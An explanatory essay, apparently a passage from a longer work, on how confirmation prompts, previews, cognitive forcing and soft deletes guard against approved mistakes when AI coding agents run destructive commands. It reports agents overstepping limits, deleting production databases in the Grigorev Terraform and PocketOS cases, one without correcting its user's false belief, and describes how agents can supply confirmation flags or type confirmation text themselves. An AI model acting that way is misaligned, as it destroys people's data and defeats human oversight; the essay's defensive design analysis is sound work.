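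Some duplicates already existed by then. Grigorev told the agent to work out which resources were new and delete only those. In the interview, he recalled also telling it not to touch production and to show him the list first. While it worked, he archived the Terraform folder on his old computer, including the state file, and copied the archive to his new computer. He thought the clean-up had finished, and pointed the agent to the archive so it could compare the new resources with the old ones.

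The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production platform. Grigorev didn't notice. The agent had been deleting resources individually, but now proposed running "terraform destroy". It argued that Terraform had created the resources, so deleting them through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev found this logical and didn't stop the agent.

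When the command finished, he still believed it had deleted only the duplicates. Then he found that the course platform was down. Terraform had deleted its database, private network, servers and load balancers. The automatic backups were deleted with the database, but AWS found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it about 24 hours later.

Grigorev let the command proceed without typing a confirmation, so the incident wasn't a failure of typed confirmation. In his newsletter's timeline, he attributes the loss to a Terraform "auto-approve" command, which doesn't wait for an answer. According to Rootly's summary, he approved the command, and he remembers thinking "Let's nuke it", but neither account describes him answering a prompt.

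He understood the command well, since he teaches Terraform, but he didn't know that the folder now contained the production state file. The agent didn't correct this misunderstanding when it said, accurately, that Terraform had created the duplicates. Terraform had also created the production database. The agent's argument would have been sound if the state file had listed only the duplicates.

Grigorev would have stopped if he had been told he was deleting the course platform's database, but not if he had been told only that he was running `terraform destroy`. As at Citibank, he carried out the plan he intended but misunderstood what it would do.

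Using the agent seems to have kept Grigorev from realizing that his production state was in the working folder. He told Rootly that, working by hand, he would not have unpacked the state there and then run "terraform destroy". He says this in hindsight, but it is plausible, because unpacking the archive himself would have shown him what was in the folder. The agent wasn't the only cause, since Grigorev forgot the state file and chose to combine the two projects against the agent's advice.

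The most dangerous step also looked harmless. If he had left permission prompts on, Claude Code might have asked him to approve unpacking an archive he had just supplied, and he would have had little reason to refuse.

### What would a typed "yes" have changed?

By default, "terraform destroy" lists the resources it will delete and waits for the user to type "yes". If Grigorev had seen only the prompt, without the list, he would almost certainly have typed "yes", because he wanted the command to run and thought it was safe.

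The pause might have helped him a little, because he knew that the archive contained the production state and might have wondered what the agent had done with it. But he thought the agent was using the archive for a comparison, so he would have needed to doubt that before checking the folder.

Reading the list would have given him a much better chance. Earlier that night, he had stopped the agent because a list of new resources was far longer than he expected, so he was willing to act on a list that conflicted with his belief, at least when the conflict was large.

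Even so, the list might have been less clear than it seems in hindsight. Terraform had made the duplicates from the same configuration as the originals, so some of them probably had the same Terraform labels, which could have reassured someone who expected to delete duplicates. The length of the list might have alerted him, since he had interrupted Terraform before it could duplicate everything. A creation date from years earlier would have been harder to explain away, as would the number of stored answers, which was more than 1.9 million after the recovery.

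The typed "yes" would still have been useful, because it makes Terraform wait while the user reads the list. With automatic approval, the list may appear just as the deletion begins. The wait gives the user time to find a fact that contradicts their belief, but they can also type "yes" without looking for one.

### When the agent can answer the prompt

Many command-line programs let users skip confirmation by adding a flag, or short option, to a command. In Terraform, the flag is "-auto-approve". GitHub's command-line manual page *gh repo delete* lists "--yes", which confirms a deletion without prompting. On GitHub's website, a person has to click through warnings and type the repository's name, but a single command can name the repository and confirm its deletion if the user has given GitHub's command-line program permission to delete repositories.

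These flags have a legitimate use in scheduled scripts, which often run when nobody is there to type "yes". The person who wrote the script has usually decided in advance what it should delete. But an agent may decide to use the flag while it is working, before any human has considered that particular deletion.

A coding agent usually has its own permission prompt, which asks the user whether it may run a command. If the agent proposes "gh repo delete" with "--yes", the agent has already supplied GitHub's confirmation, and the user may still have to approve the command, but only by clicking. Users can also turn off the agent's prompts. Claude Code's flag for this is "--dangerously-skip-permissions", which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls unsafe in most situations. With both sets of prompts off, an agent can delete a repository without a human doing anything at that moment.

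Removing the flags wouldn't restore the check if the agent can type. An agent that controls a browser can read "orders-2" in a dialog, type it into the box and press the button. The match then provides no evidence about what the human knows or intends. The typing check could still catch an error by the agent if the agent took the name from the user's request instead of the dialog. To check the human, the software has to put the step where the agent can't complete it.

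Deleting a database can require very little typing. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, with a single request to PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. The deletion took nine seconds, according to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in a press report archived by the AI Incident Database (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway later restored the data.

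The agent had used Railway's API, which lets programs send instructions to the provider. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about another deletion that month, a Railway employee explained that this kind of API request deleted data immediately and permanently. Deletions through the company's website had a 48-hour recovery period. Crane is the source for what the agent did, but the employee's reply supports his account of how the deletion could happen so fast. If Railway had required the word DELETE in the request, the agent could have included it.

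### What an approval rate leaves out

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Many users may be clicking reflexively, as the company thinks, but the rate alone doesn't show that any approval was wrong. Most of the commands were probably safe and right to approve.

Suppose people answer 10,000 prompts, 100 of which are for dangerous commands, and refuse 300. Their approval rate is 97 per cent whether those refusals include every dangerous command or none of them. To tell the difference, researchers have to know which commands were dangerous.

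Users are much less likely to approve when Claude Code presents a plan for the work, and reject 39 per cent of plans. They may examine plans more closely, perhaps because a plan is easier to compare with what they want. But they may also reject a safe plan because they want something different, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how many bad plans they catch.

Another comparison comes closer to counting wrong approvals. Anthropic used an AI model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. The model found severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those where the automatic checker reviewed commands instead. Because these percentages apply only to flagged sessions, they don't show how common such harm is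 overall. Users may also have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. An approval rate leaves out the commands in those sessions because users were never asked to approve them.

### Dangerous commands and unwanted extras

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research company, who worked with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, so Anthropic knew the right answer was to refuse. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) did. The automatic checker blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

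About 17 per cent of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5 per cent of those who had already answered at least 50 prompts. This difference is consistent with habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through more prompts first may have been faster and less careful from the start.

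Many of these approvals were probably slips rather than mistakes. Most testers would presumably have stopped if a colleague had told them what the command would do, so approving it unread was closer to a capture slip. The testers only had to click, and a more demanding confirmation might have helped, as re-entering a patient's details helped clinicians. Some testers may have read the command and not cared what happened to a test machine. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making the automatic checker the default, so an independent replication would be valuable.

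Yan studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. Participants had a clearer standard for judging actions, because an attentive approver could compare each one with the assigned task.

One group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as deleting something or spending money. For each kind, they could allow it, forbid it or have the agent ask. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so the agent left most of the decisions to prompts. Of this group's unrequested actions, 148 went ahead, or about 60 per cent, and people had approved 133 of those. Not every approval was necessarily an error, since some people may have liked the extra help.

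Another group approved every action separately and blocked more of the unrequested ones than the group with rules did, by 20 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 32). They answered 18 prompts each, compared with an average of 10.9 in the other group, so fewer prompts didn't make people more careful here. Because the two designs also differed in other ways, the study can't show that the extra prompts caused the improvement.

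### Errors that survive a careful look

The errors in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) were harder to see. In the study, 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent wrote code with a defect that the supplied checks didn't detect. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39 per cent.

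Participants were rarely in doubt when they missed it. In 34 of the 43 failed attempts, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. These approvals fit the definition of a mistake well, since participants accepted the code intentionally because they believed it was correct.

In 65 of the 71 attempts, participants did some checking beyond what the study required. But in 23 attempts the checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the code was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the example might not have exposed this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should then be zero.

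In 35 attempts, participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect. In five of those, they didn't realise what the evidence meant and accepted the code with the contradicting fact on the screen, much as the Citigroup trader accepted a basket of $196 billion.

After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, they fixed 51 per cent of the hidden defects in the next three tasks, up from 28 per cent. The share of attempts with any extra checking stayed at about 92 per cent, but participants chose more relevant checks and interpreted the results better. More frequent checking therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though practice may explain part of it. A rule requiring one additional check would have changed little, because participants already did one in nearly every attempt.

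Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. This doesn't show that friction would help people find defects by making them wait longer, because someone who finds a defect then spends time fixing it. The study also involved reviewing small pieces of code, and detection rates ranged from 8 to 75 per cent across tasks.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people can accept a wrong answer because the process behind it looks sensible. In one of their studies, 12 people used three kinds of summary to judge whether a browser agent had answered questions correctly. They recognised only 39 per cent of the wrong answers as wrong when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although the questions differed between designs. People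 who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's steps seemed reasonable or logical, which is the same reason Grigorev gave for letting "terraform destroy" run.

The researchers then built an interface around the list of requirements and assumptions and compared it with the original one, using 12 new participants. Overall accuracy was 77 per cent with the new interface and 73 per cent with the old. The published figures imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the whole difference came from their accepting two more correct answers with the new one. When participants wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old.

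The new interface showed a green check mark beside each requirement that the agent's record listed as complete, even if the record was wrong. This may have made people more confident, though the study was too small to establish the cause. A confirmation prompt that took its facts from the agent would have the same problem.

### Attention during a long task

People can also miss the step that would have changed their judgment. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised agents on a split screen, with the agent's written plan on one side and its actions on the other. Eight described switching between the two, and they often missed actions because the screen changed quickly. Grigorev also missed a crucial step, when his agent replaced the state file.

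More frequent confirmation could catch such a step before later ones depend on it. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) tested this with 48 participants. Confirming at intermediate points instead of only at the end cut task completion time by 13.5 per cent, and 81 per cent of participants preferred it. People can correct an early error faster if the agent hasn't yet built on it. These figures don't show whether participants noticed more errors.

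Developers who read an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check the actions it proposes with the same care. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action, including running destructive commands and reading secret files. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67 per cent, and chance could easily explain the difference.

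Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the rest. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. These figures are self-reported, and approving a routine action quickly may be sensible.

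In the survey, developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in each file, less often approved destructive commands without close review. This doesn't prove that reading diffs caused the difference, since these developers may be more careful in general. But a diff also gives an approver something specific to examine, unlike a bare approval request.

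## Can friction be designed to catch mistakes too?

A critic of the claim could say that friction can make people reconsider a request as well as confirm it. A pause leaves time for second thoughts, and a demanding task can make someone reason about a belief they had taken for granted. An engineer who has to explain why orders-2 is safe to delete may realise that they never checked. The critic can accept that mistaken people sincerely want to go ahead and still argue that thinking about it may change their minds.

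Confirmation steps that seem to catch mistakes usually do several things at once. They can require effort, such as typing "orders-2", draw attention to a fact already on the screen, such as the date of the last order, or supply new information, such as the number of orders that exist nowhere else. If a step that does all three catches a mistake, the effort may have contributed nothing, so it matters which of the three an experiment varied.

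### Drawing attention to a misspelled name

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tested ways of making people look at one line of a security dialog. They recruited people online to review three games and secretly ran the third game's website, which showed an imitation of a Windows dialog for installing Microsoft's Silverlight plug-in. For some participants, the publisher was listed as "Microsoft Corporation", and for others as "Miicr0s0ft Corporation". In all, 2,277 people reached the dialog.

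Anyone who installed the fake plug-in thinking it came from Microsoft made a mistake rather than a slip. They meant to install that program and were wrong about who had made it, much as the engineer is wrong about what orders-2 contains.

The misspelling was on the screen in every version of the dialog. With a plain dialog, 61 per cent of people installed the fake program and 63 per cent installed the genuine one, so the misspelling made almost no difference. When people had to retype the publisher's name, without pasting, 32 per cent installed the fake program and 60 per cent installed the genuine one. Installations of the genuine program barely fell, so retyping mainly discouraged the installations that people had reason to refuse, rather than discouraging all installations by being tedious.

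Another version worked about as well as retyping without making people type. A yellow highlight spread from the install option to the publisher's name, and the install option stayed disabled for five seconds. But with a small pop-up that asked people to look at the publisher's name and closed when they clicked OK, 55 per cent of people installed the fake.

Retyping therefore cut installations of the fake program by 47 per cent, which is good evidence that friction can catch mistakes. In the earlier worked example with 2 slips and 18 mistakes, also stopping 47 per cent of the mistakes would leave about 10.7 errors instead of 19.2. But the name "Miicr0s0ft" contradicts the belief that Microsoft made the program. The engineer who retypes "orders-2" shouldn't expect the same benefit, because that name fits the belief that the database is a spare copy.

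Attention also didn't always change people's decisions. Of the 31 people who retyped the fake name and installed the program anyway, 23 later identified the name correctly in a questionnaire. The other eight failed to identify it despite having typed it. In pilot tests, people who had noticed the misspelling often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

The researchers also tested a dialog with added information, which said that the program was too new for antivirus software to recognise. With this dialog, 43 per cent installed the fake, fewer than with the plain dialog, but 64 per cent installed the genuine one, about the same as before. The warning applied equally to both programs, so it may have worked mainly by adding to the suspicion that the odd name had already raised. The researchers thought the result too weak to justify testing this version again.

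### When a step only slows people down

In a second experiment, 573 people saw a game request permission to use either a website cookie, which is harmless, or all the files on their computer. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues compared a five-second wait with a ten-second one to test whether the delay explained the success of the moving highlight. The table gives the results for the main designs in both experiments.

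| Design | Installed the fake program | Installed the genuine program | Granted access to all files | Granted a cookie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dialog | 61% | 63% | 51% | 57% |
| Pop-up asking people to look | 55% | 68% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Highlight and 5-second wait | 31% | 60% | 27% | 36% |
| Highlight and 10-second wait | Not tested | Not tested | 19% | 24% |
| Retyping | 32% | 60% | 7% | 23% |

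Doubling the wait from five to ten seconds reduced approvals of dangerous requests by 8 percentage points and of harmless ones by about 13. The longer wait seems to have made people give up more often without helping them tell bad requests from good ones. Retyping also discouraged many people from granting the cookie, although it had hardly affected installations of the genuine program.

Each design other than the plain dialog was tested on only about 30 to 40 people. Retyping was the only one that beat the plain dialog by more than chance could easily explain, and only when the researchers counted just the people who granted access to all files and couldn't say afterwards what they had granted. The experiment can't rule out a small benefit from longer waits. It does show that counting refusals isn't enough, because a step that makes everyone refuse more often will stop some mistakes but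 also a lot of useful work.

### A line that people have learned to skip

Directing attention might work only while a design is new. In a third experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had 872 people dismiss the same dialog repeatedly. One line was irrelevant until it changed to an instruction to press "No" to finish early. The first time this instruction appeared, 14 per cent of people with the plain dialog pressed "No", compared with nearly three-quarters of those who had to retype the line.

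Yellow text on a black background did well in the first experiment, where 39 per cent of people installed the fake program and 65 per cent installed the genuine one. But after repeated exposure, only 15 per cent noticed the new instruction in that colouring, so a warning colour alone doesn't ensure that people read the text.

The 2013 experiment couldn't measure how much attention people had lost, because everybody saw the dialog many times before the change. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues repeated it in 2014 (*Harder to Ignore?*) with additional groups who saw the dialog fewer times. When the dialog had no special design, the share of people who responded to the change fell to a third with more repetition. The share didn't fall with more repetition under either of two designs that forced people to interact with the line that changed.

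These results support steps that make people interact with the important fact instead of just displaying it. However, participants only had to notice an instruction, which is easier than giving up a belief. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues also point out that the more annoying designs gave people a stronger reason to look for ways around them.

The designs also slow people down. Retyping took longest in both security experiments. Another design, which made people drag the pointer across the line, took a median of 37 seconds the first time and under five seconds after practice. It still added three or four seconds to each dialog.

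### Making people think before they see the answer

A designer can also use cognitive forcing, a procedure meant to make people reason before they accept an answer, for example by having them commit to their own answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it on people taking advice from an AI system.

The study's 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replaced it with a low-carbohydrate ingredient of similar flavour. A simulated AI recommended a replacement and gave an explanation. In a quarter of the questions, it misidentified the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and recommended replacing the wrong one.

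Some participants saw the recommendation at once. Others used one of three forcing designs: they answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the recommendation, or had to click a button to see it.

When the AI was wrong, participants who immediately saw its advice chose the wrong ingredient it recommended 64 per cent of the time. With cognitive forcing, that fell to 48 per cent, and the share who found the right ingredient rose from 8 to 27 per cent. But people who answered the same questions without AI found the right ingredient 49 per cent of the time, so cognitive forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice.

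Cognitive forcing also didn't improve accuracy overall. Participants found the right ingredient about 57 per cent of the time with it and 56 per cent without it. Since they did better with it when the advice was wrong, they probably did slightly worse when the advice was right. An approver who becomes more sceptical of an agent may also refuse some good actions as well as bad ones. That can be worthwhile for deleting databases, where a wrong approval does far more harm than a wrong refusal, but not for routine commands.

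People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64) but not more difficult. The researchers measured "need for cognition", which is how motivated someone is to do effortful thinking. Among people high in it, the share who got the whole substitution right when the AI was wrong rose from 2 to 11 per cent. Among people low in it, the share rose from 3 to 6 per cent, which could easily be chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to remove, so they differed on the harder task of getting the whole substitution right.

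The three forcing designs didn't differ measurably from each other. Waiting 30 seconds seemed to help about as much as giving an answer first, which supports the critic's view that a pause can prompt reasoning. But participants could see the photograph while they waited, so they could work out their own answer. An approver who sees only "Delete orders-2?" has no comparable evidence.

### Later experiments on AI advice

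*AI Watchdog*, a 2026 paper on protecting people from manipulative AI conversations, summarises an experiment in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients would be violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on those judgments, particularly among people low in need for cognition. So the benefit that Buçinca and colleagues found with meals doesn't carry over to every kind of judgment.

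In another experiment, people saw only part of an AI's solution and had to do some of the work themselves. They relied on wrong answers less than people who got no explanation, but more than people who saw the complete solution, so in this case seeing the rest of the solution helped more than having to work it out.

Information can also take too much effort to use. Across five further studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking the explanation was easier than doing the task. A preview probably won't help an approver much either if checking it takes longer than investigating the database directly.

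*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested asking people questions about an AI's plan, which is closer to what someone approving an agent's actions has to judge. The 214 participants did writing tasks, such as analysing a set of product reviews, using an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify assumptions behind the plan. Another had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different. A third did both, and a fourth did neither.

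Identifying assumptions reduced overreliance on the AI the most, without increasing mental load. Doing both exercises may have been ineffective or even harmful, so more reasoning work isn't automatically better. Participants thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, although it was less effective, so designers who ask users which prompt they prefer could choose the wrong one.

The assumptions question could have helped Alexey Grigorev, whose agent deleted his course platform. For "terraform destroy" to remove only duplicates, the state file had to list nothing else. He wouldn't have learned from the question that the agent had replaced the file, but it could have led him to check what the file listed. He might not have thought of that assumption, though, even if asked.

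### Cognitive forcing in medical diagnosis

Doctors and psychologists have tried for years to prevent mistaken diagnoses by making clinicians reason more carefully. The results have been mixed.

*Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, 2014) reported on 191 medical students, 145 of whom attended a 90-minute seminar that taught them to watch for two errors: stopping after finding one diagnosis when the patient has two, and choosing a common diagnosis that comes easily to mind when a rarer one is correct. More than three weeks later, all the students took a computer-based exam that included cases of both kinds.

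The seminar made no measurable difference. In the cases with two diagnoses, 52 per cent of trained students and 48 per cent of the others searched for a second one. In the cases with an uncommon diagnosis, 45 per cent of each group found it. When there was no second diagnosis, 64 per cent of trained students and 77 per cent of the others reported one, a difference that could be due to chance.

The study has limited relevance to confirmation steps, because it tested whether students remembered a lesson weeks later, not whether a prompt at the moment of decision would help. It also wasn't randomised, as the researchers trained the first eight groups and used the next three as controls. With so few controls, they could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 percentage points or more, so they might have missed a smaller benefit.

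In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) tested a checklist called SLOW in a randomised trial. Doctors and medical students worked through ten written cases online, and one group had to complete the checklist after each case before continuing. It prompted them to ask whether they were sure, what was lacking, whether the opposite might be true and what the worst case was.

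The checklist group got 2.8 cases right on average and the control group 3.1, a difference that could easily be chance (95 per cent confidence interval for the difference −0.94 to 0.45). The two groups took about the same time, 1,472 seconds for the checklist group and 1,359 for the control group. O'Sullivan and Schofield suspected that some people had simply clicked through the checklist. Of 300 people who signed up, only 76 gave usable answers, fewer than half the number the researchers had planned for, so a modest benefit can't be ruled out.

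In separate interviews, doctors who used the checklist said they liked it and felt it made them more thoughtful. Some made safer plans for the patient even when their diagnosis was wrong. But the trial does not support their impression that it made them more accurate.

Other trials had better results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes one in which a mnemonic checklist improved medical students' decisions on written cases. In a randomised trial by Jenkins, mental health professionals who had learned about cognitive errors made fewer mistakes diagnosing bipolar disorder in children. So general advice to reason carefully helps only sometimes.

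A checklist like SLOW can miss mistakes. "Are you sure?" gives the doctor no information about the patient, so a doctor who feels sure can answer yes, as the officer in Hawaii did. "What is lacking?" is a better question, but it only helps a doctor who can think of something missing.

### Asking what a drug is for

Some hospital software uses a more specific prompt. If a clinician orders a drug and the patient's record lists no indication for it (a condition the drug is meant to treat), an indication alert prompts the clinician to add one. The alert directs attention to the patient's problems and shows that the record contains no reason for the drug, which the clinician may not have known.

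Lambert's *Preventing Wrong-Drug and Wrong-Patient Errors with Indication Alerts in CPOE Systems* reports a non-randomised trial in two US health systems. The researchers compared the weekly rates of several events in the 33 weeks before the alerts began and the 65 weeks after, allowing for existing trends.

Lambert and colleagues counted orders that clinicians started but abandoned before signing, and then placed for another patient or with a similarly named drug within 10 minutes. Abandoned orders for the wrong patient rose from 156 to 276 per 100,000 orders that met the conditions for an alert, and those for the wrong drug rose from 280 to 373. They interpret each of these as an error the clinician caught in time.

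This is promising, but it isn't clear evidence that the alerts catch mistakes. The researchers counted an order as a wrong-drug error only if the names of the abandoned drug and its replacement looked or sounded alike. Similar names invite description slips, so many of the abandoned orders may have been slips. *Indication Alerts Intercept Drug Name Confusion Errors* (Galanter, Bryson and colleagues, 2014) had studied the same kind of alert as a way to catch drug name confusion.

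An indication alert could catch some mistakes that the researchers didn't count. Suppose a doctor wrongly believes that a drug treats gout. The doctor looks for gout among the conditions the alert lists for that drug, doesn't find it, and has a reason to reconsider. If they then choose a drug with a completely different name, the study wouldn't count the correction. But the alert can't help a doctor who knows what the drug treats but has misdiagnosed the patient. That doctor will select the condition they believe the patient has, and the software will add the wrong diagnosis to the record.

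It is also unclear how many wrong orders the alerts prevented. If they had stopped clinicians from signing orders that they would later have cancelled, cancellations should have fallen. But cancellations of wrong-patient orders didn't fall, and cancellations of wrong-drug orders declined only gradually. The alerts may have caught errors that nobody would have noticed after signing, or interrupted clinicians who were about to correct themselves.

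The alerts appeared 291,452 times after they went live, or for about one in eight completed orders of the drugs in the study. Clinicians had to make extra clicks for common drugs, and one of the systems switched the alerts off in emergency and urgent care after complaints. But the alerts also raised the share of eligible orders for which clinicians added a diagnosis to the record from 20 per cent to about 65 per cent, and reviewers had judged about nine in ten such additions accurate.

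### One approval prompt, three ways

The same choices arise when an agent asks permission to delete a database. Suppose an engineer has asked an agent to clear out unused databases, and the agent proposes deleting orders-2. The engineer thinks it is a spare copy. The prompt could take one of these forms:

1. "To delete this database, type orders-2."
2. "This will permanently delete orders-2, a live database containing 1,204,611 rows."
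3. "Before you see the details, say whether you expect this to delete a live database, and about how many rows it contains." The software then displays the text of the second prompt beside the engineer's answers.

The first prompt requires effort and draws attention to the name. The second is a preview, in which the system that will carry out an action shows what the action would change. Here that system is the database service, not the agent. The third adds cognitive forcing to the preview.

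The prompts could expose different false beliefs.

| What the engineer wrongly believes | Typing the name | Reading the preview | Predicting, then comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has selected orders-1 | Possibly, if they notice the name | Possibly, from the name or the word "live" | Likely, if they expect an idle database |
| orders-2 is a spare copy | No | Yes, if they read "live" | Yes, through a conflict with their answer |
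| orders-2 is nearly empty | No | Yes, if they read the number | Yes, through a conflict with their answer |
| A separate backup of orders-2 exists | No | No | No |
| The company no longer needs the orders | No | No | No |

An engineer who thinks orders-2 is a spare copy needs to see the word "live" in the preview, because a spare copy could have as many rows as the original. One who thinks the database is nearly empty needs to see the row count. A designer therefore has to consider which false beliefs people are likely to have before deciding what a preview should show.

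Neither form of preview helps with the last two beliefs. Adding "no backup exists" to the preview would address one of them, if the service could confirm it. No database service can tell whether the company still needs the orders, so someone at the company has to know.

The prediction makes the preview harder to skim. An engineer who has just answered "not live, about 2,000 rows" will see "live, 1,204,611 rows" beside it. Citibank's staff, who expected to send $7.8 million, and Jakub Roztočil, who expected a repository with no stars, would have seen a similar mismatch. An approver may have no idea how many rows to expect, so the prompt should accept "I don't know". Someone who has to admit this learns that they need to look before approving.

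The evidence for asking for a prediction is weaker than the evidence for directing attention to a useful fact. In the closest experiment, Buçinca and colleagues had people answer before seeing the AI's advice, and this did not work measurably better than a 30-second wait. Making a prediction also takes effort each time, and people might learn to enter whatever usually matches. It would make sense to reserve predictions for rare and irreversible actions, and to test them against the preview alone before relying on them.

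### If the preview is wrong or too long

A wrong preview could be worse than none. Suppose the service takes the word "live" from a label that somebody set by hand and nobody updated when the company moved its current orders to orders-2. The preview would then describe the database as an archive, and the engineer would approve with more confidence than before. The Citigroup trader similarly relied on a wrong field. Facts that the service measures itself, such as whether programs are connected to the database now, are safer than labels.

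A prediction can expose some faulty previews. An engineer who knows that orders-2 is busy and predicts "live" will be surprised by "archive" and may investigate. But if the engineer also thinks orders-2 is an archive, the prediction will match the faulty preview, and each will seem to confirm the other.

A preview can also become wrong after the service computes it. Grigorev's agent replaced the state file before proposing "terraform destroy". A preview from before the replacement would presumably have listed only the duplicates, so he could have approved it correctly and still lost his platform. To prevent this, the system should check again immediately before acting and ask for a new approval if the effects have changed.

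An accurate preview can also be too long. If the agent proposes deleting 40 databases and orders-2 is on line 31, the engineer may never reach that line. A summary that gives only the total, "40 databases", is easy to read but doesn't show that one of them is live. A better preview would begin "1 live database and 39 with no connections in the past 90 days", name the live one, and put the full list underneath. This relies on the software sorting the databases correctly, and a live database that programs use only once a year would still end up among the 39.

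## What protects against a mistake that has been approved?

An approver can read an accurate preview, understand all of it and still be wrong. Suppose the engineer believes the company is closing the online shop that uses orders-2, when it is closing a different one. The preview shows a live database with 1,204,611 rows and no backup. This fits that belief, so the engineer approves the deletion.

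Once the engineer has approved the deletion, protection has to come from something other than their judgment at that moment. The system can keep the data recoverable or delay the deletion to give someone time to discover the error. Permissions can block the command from accessing the database. A colleague who knows which shop is closing can also refuse to approve the deletion.

### Undo and soft delete

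Raskin argued in A List Apart in 2007 that designers can't stop people from forming habits, and that a louder warning only makes people want to get rid of it faster. He concluded that designers should expect wrong deletions and let people undo them. His model was Gmail, which offers an undo link as soon as someone deletes a message and also keeps the message in the trash.

Raskin was mainly concerned with slips. One reader commented that people almost always notice them within a second or two, so software only needs to hold an action back until the next command. That wouldn't help the engineer, who will go on believing that the right shop is closing until something contradicts that belief. For mistakes, the trash matters more than the undo link because the trash is still there days later.

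A soft delete works like Gmail's trash. The software marks a database as deleted and hides it from normal use, but erases it only after a set period. Until then, someone can restore it by removing the mark. Jakub Roztočil recommended soft deletes in his HTTPie post after he lost the project's stars.

The recovery period has to be longer than the time it takes to discover the mistake. If customers can't place orders, somebody will notice within minutes, and 48 hours is plenty. If accountants open the database once a quarter, even 90 days could be slightly too short. A longer period uses more storage and keeps data that someone may have had good reason to erase, such as private messages.

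A soft delete can also help people discover the mistake. In the database experiment described earlier, people mostly noticed their knowledge-based mistakes only after seeing a strange result. A soft delete takes orders-2 out of use immediately, so people can see orders failing while the data still exists.

A recovery period has to cover every way of deleting data. Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider, had a 48-hour recovery period, but it didn't cover the API request that deleted PocketOS's database. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that deletions through the API now have the same recovery period.

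### Restoring a repository on GitHub

GitHub lets owners restore some deleted repositories for 90 days. According to GitHub's *Restoring a deleted repository*, owners can do this from their settings, though a repository can take up to an hour to become available. If the repository can be restored, an owner who typed its name correctly to confirm the deletion, but decided to delete it because of a false belief, has about three months to discover the mistake and undo it.

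Restoring a repository doesn't bring back team permissions, so someone has to set up colleagues' access again. Owners also can't restore a repository themselves if it has forks, unless someone deletes or detaches them. Deleting a public repository leaves its forks in place, so a single fork is enough to block the restoration. The owner then has to ask GitHub's support staff, who take such requests only from customers on paid plans. So a popular free project is harder to restore than an experiment nobody copied, although its forks probably still contain most of the code.

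The 90-day rule did not help Roztočil, because he had made his repository private rather than deleting it. He later pointed out that GitHub had restored another project's deleted repository with all its forks and stars. His loss was probably reversible too, but only if GitHub chose to reverse it.

### When undo doesn't restore everything

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring exactly what an agent has changed. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, whoever is responsible for the action must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. The owner of a forked repository doesn't meet the second condition, because GitHub's staff have to step in.

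Waghmare and Sufi also tested several undo procedures on small files and databases. When someone edited a file after the agent did, restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the later edit too. Merging the versions preserved the later edit if it was in a separate paragraph. If both edits changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged. In a database, removing a table that the agent had created also removed a row that someone had added since. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check against the original state would not have detected the loss.

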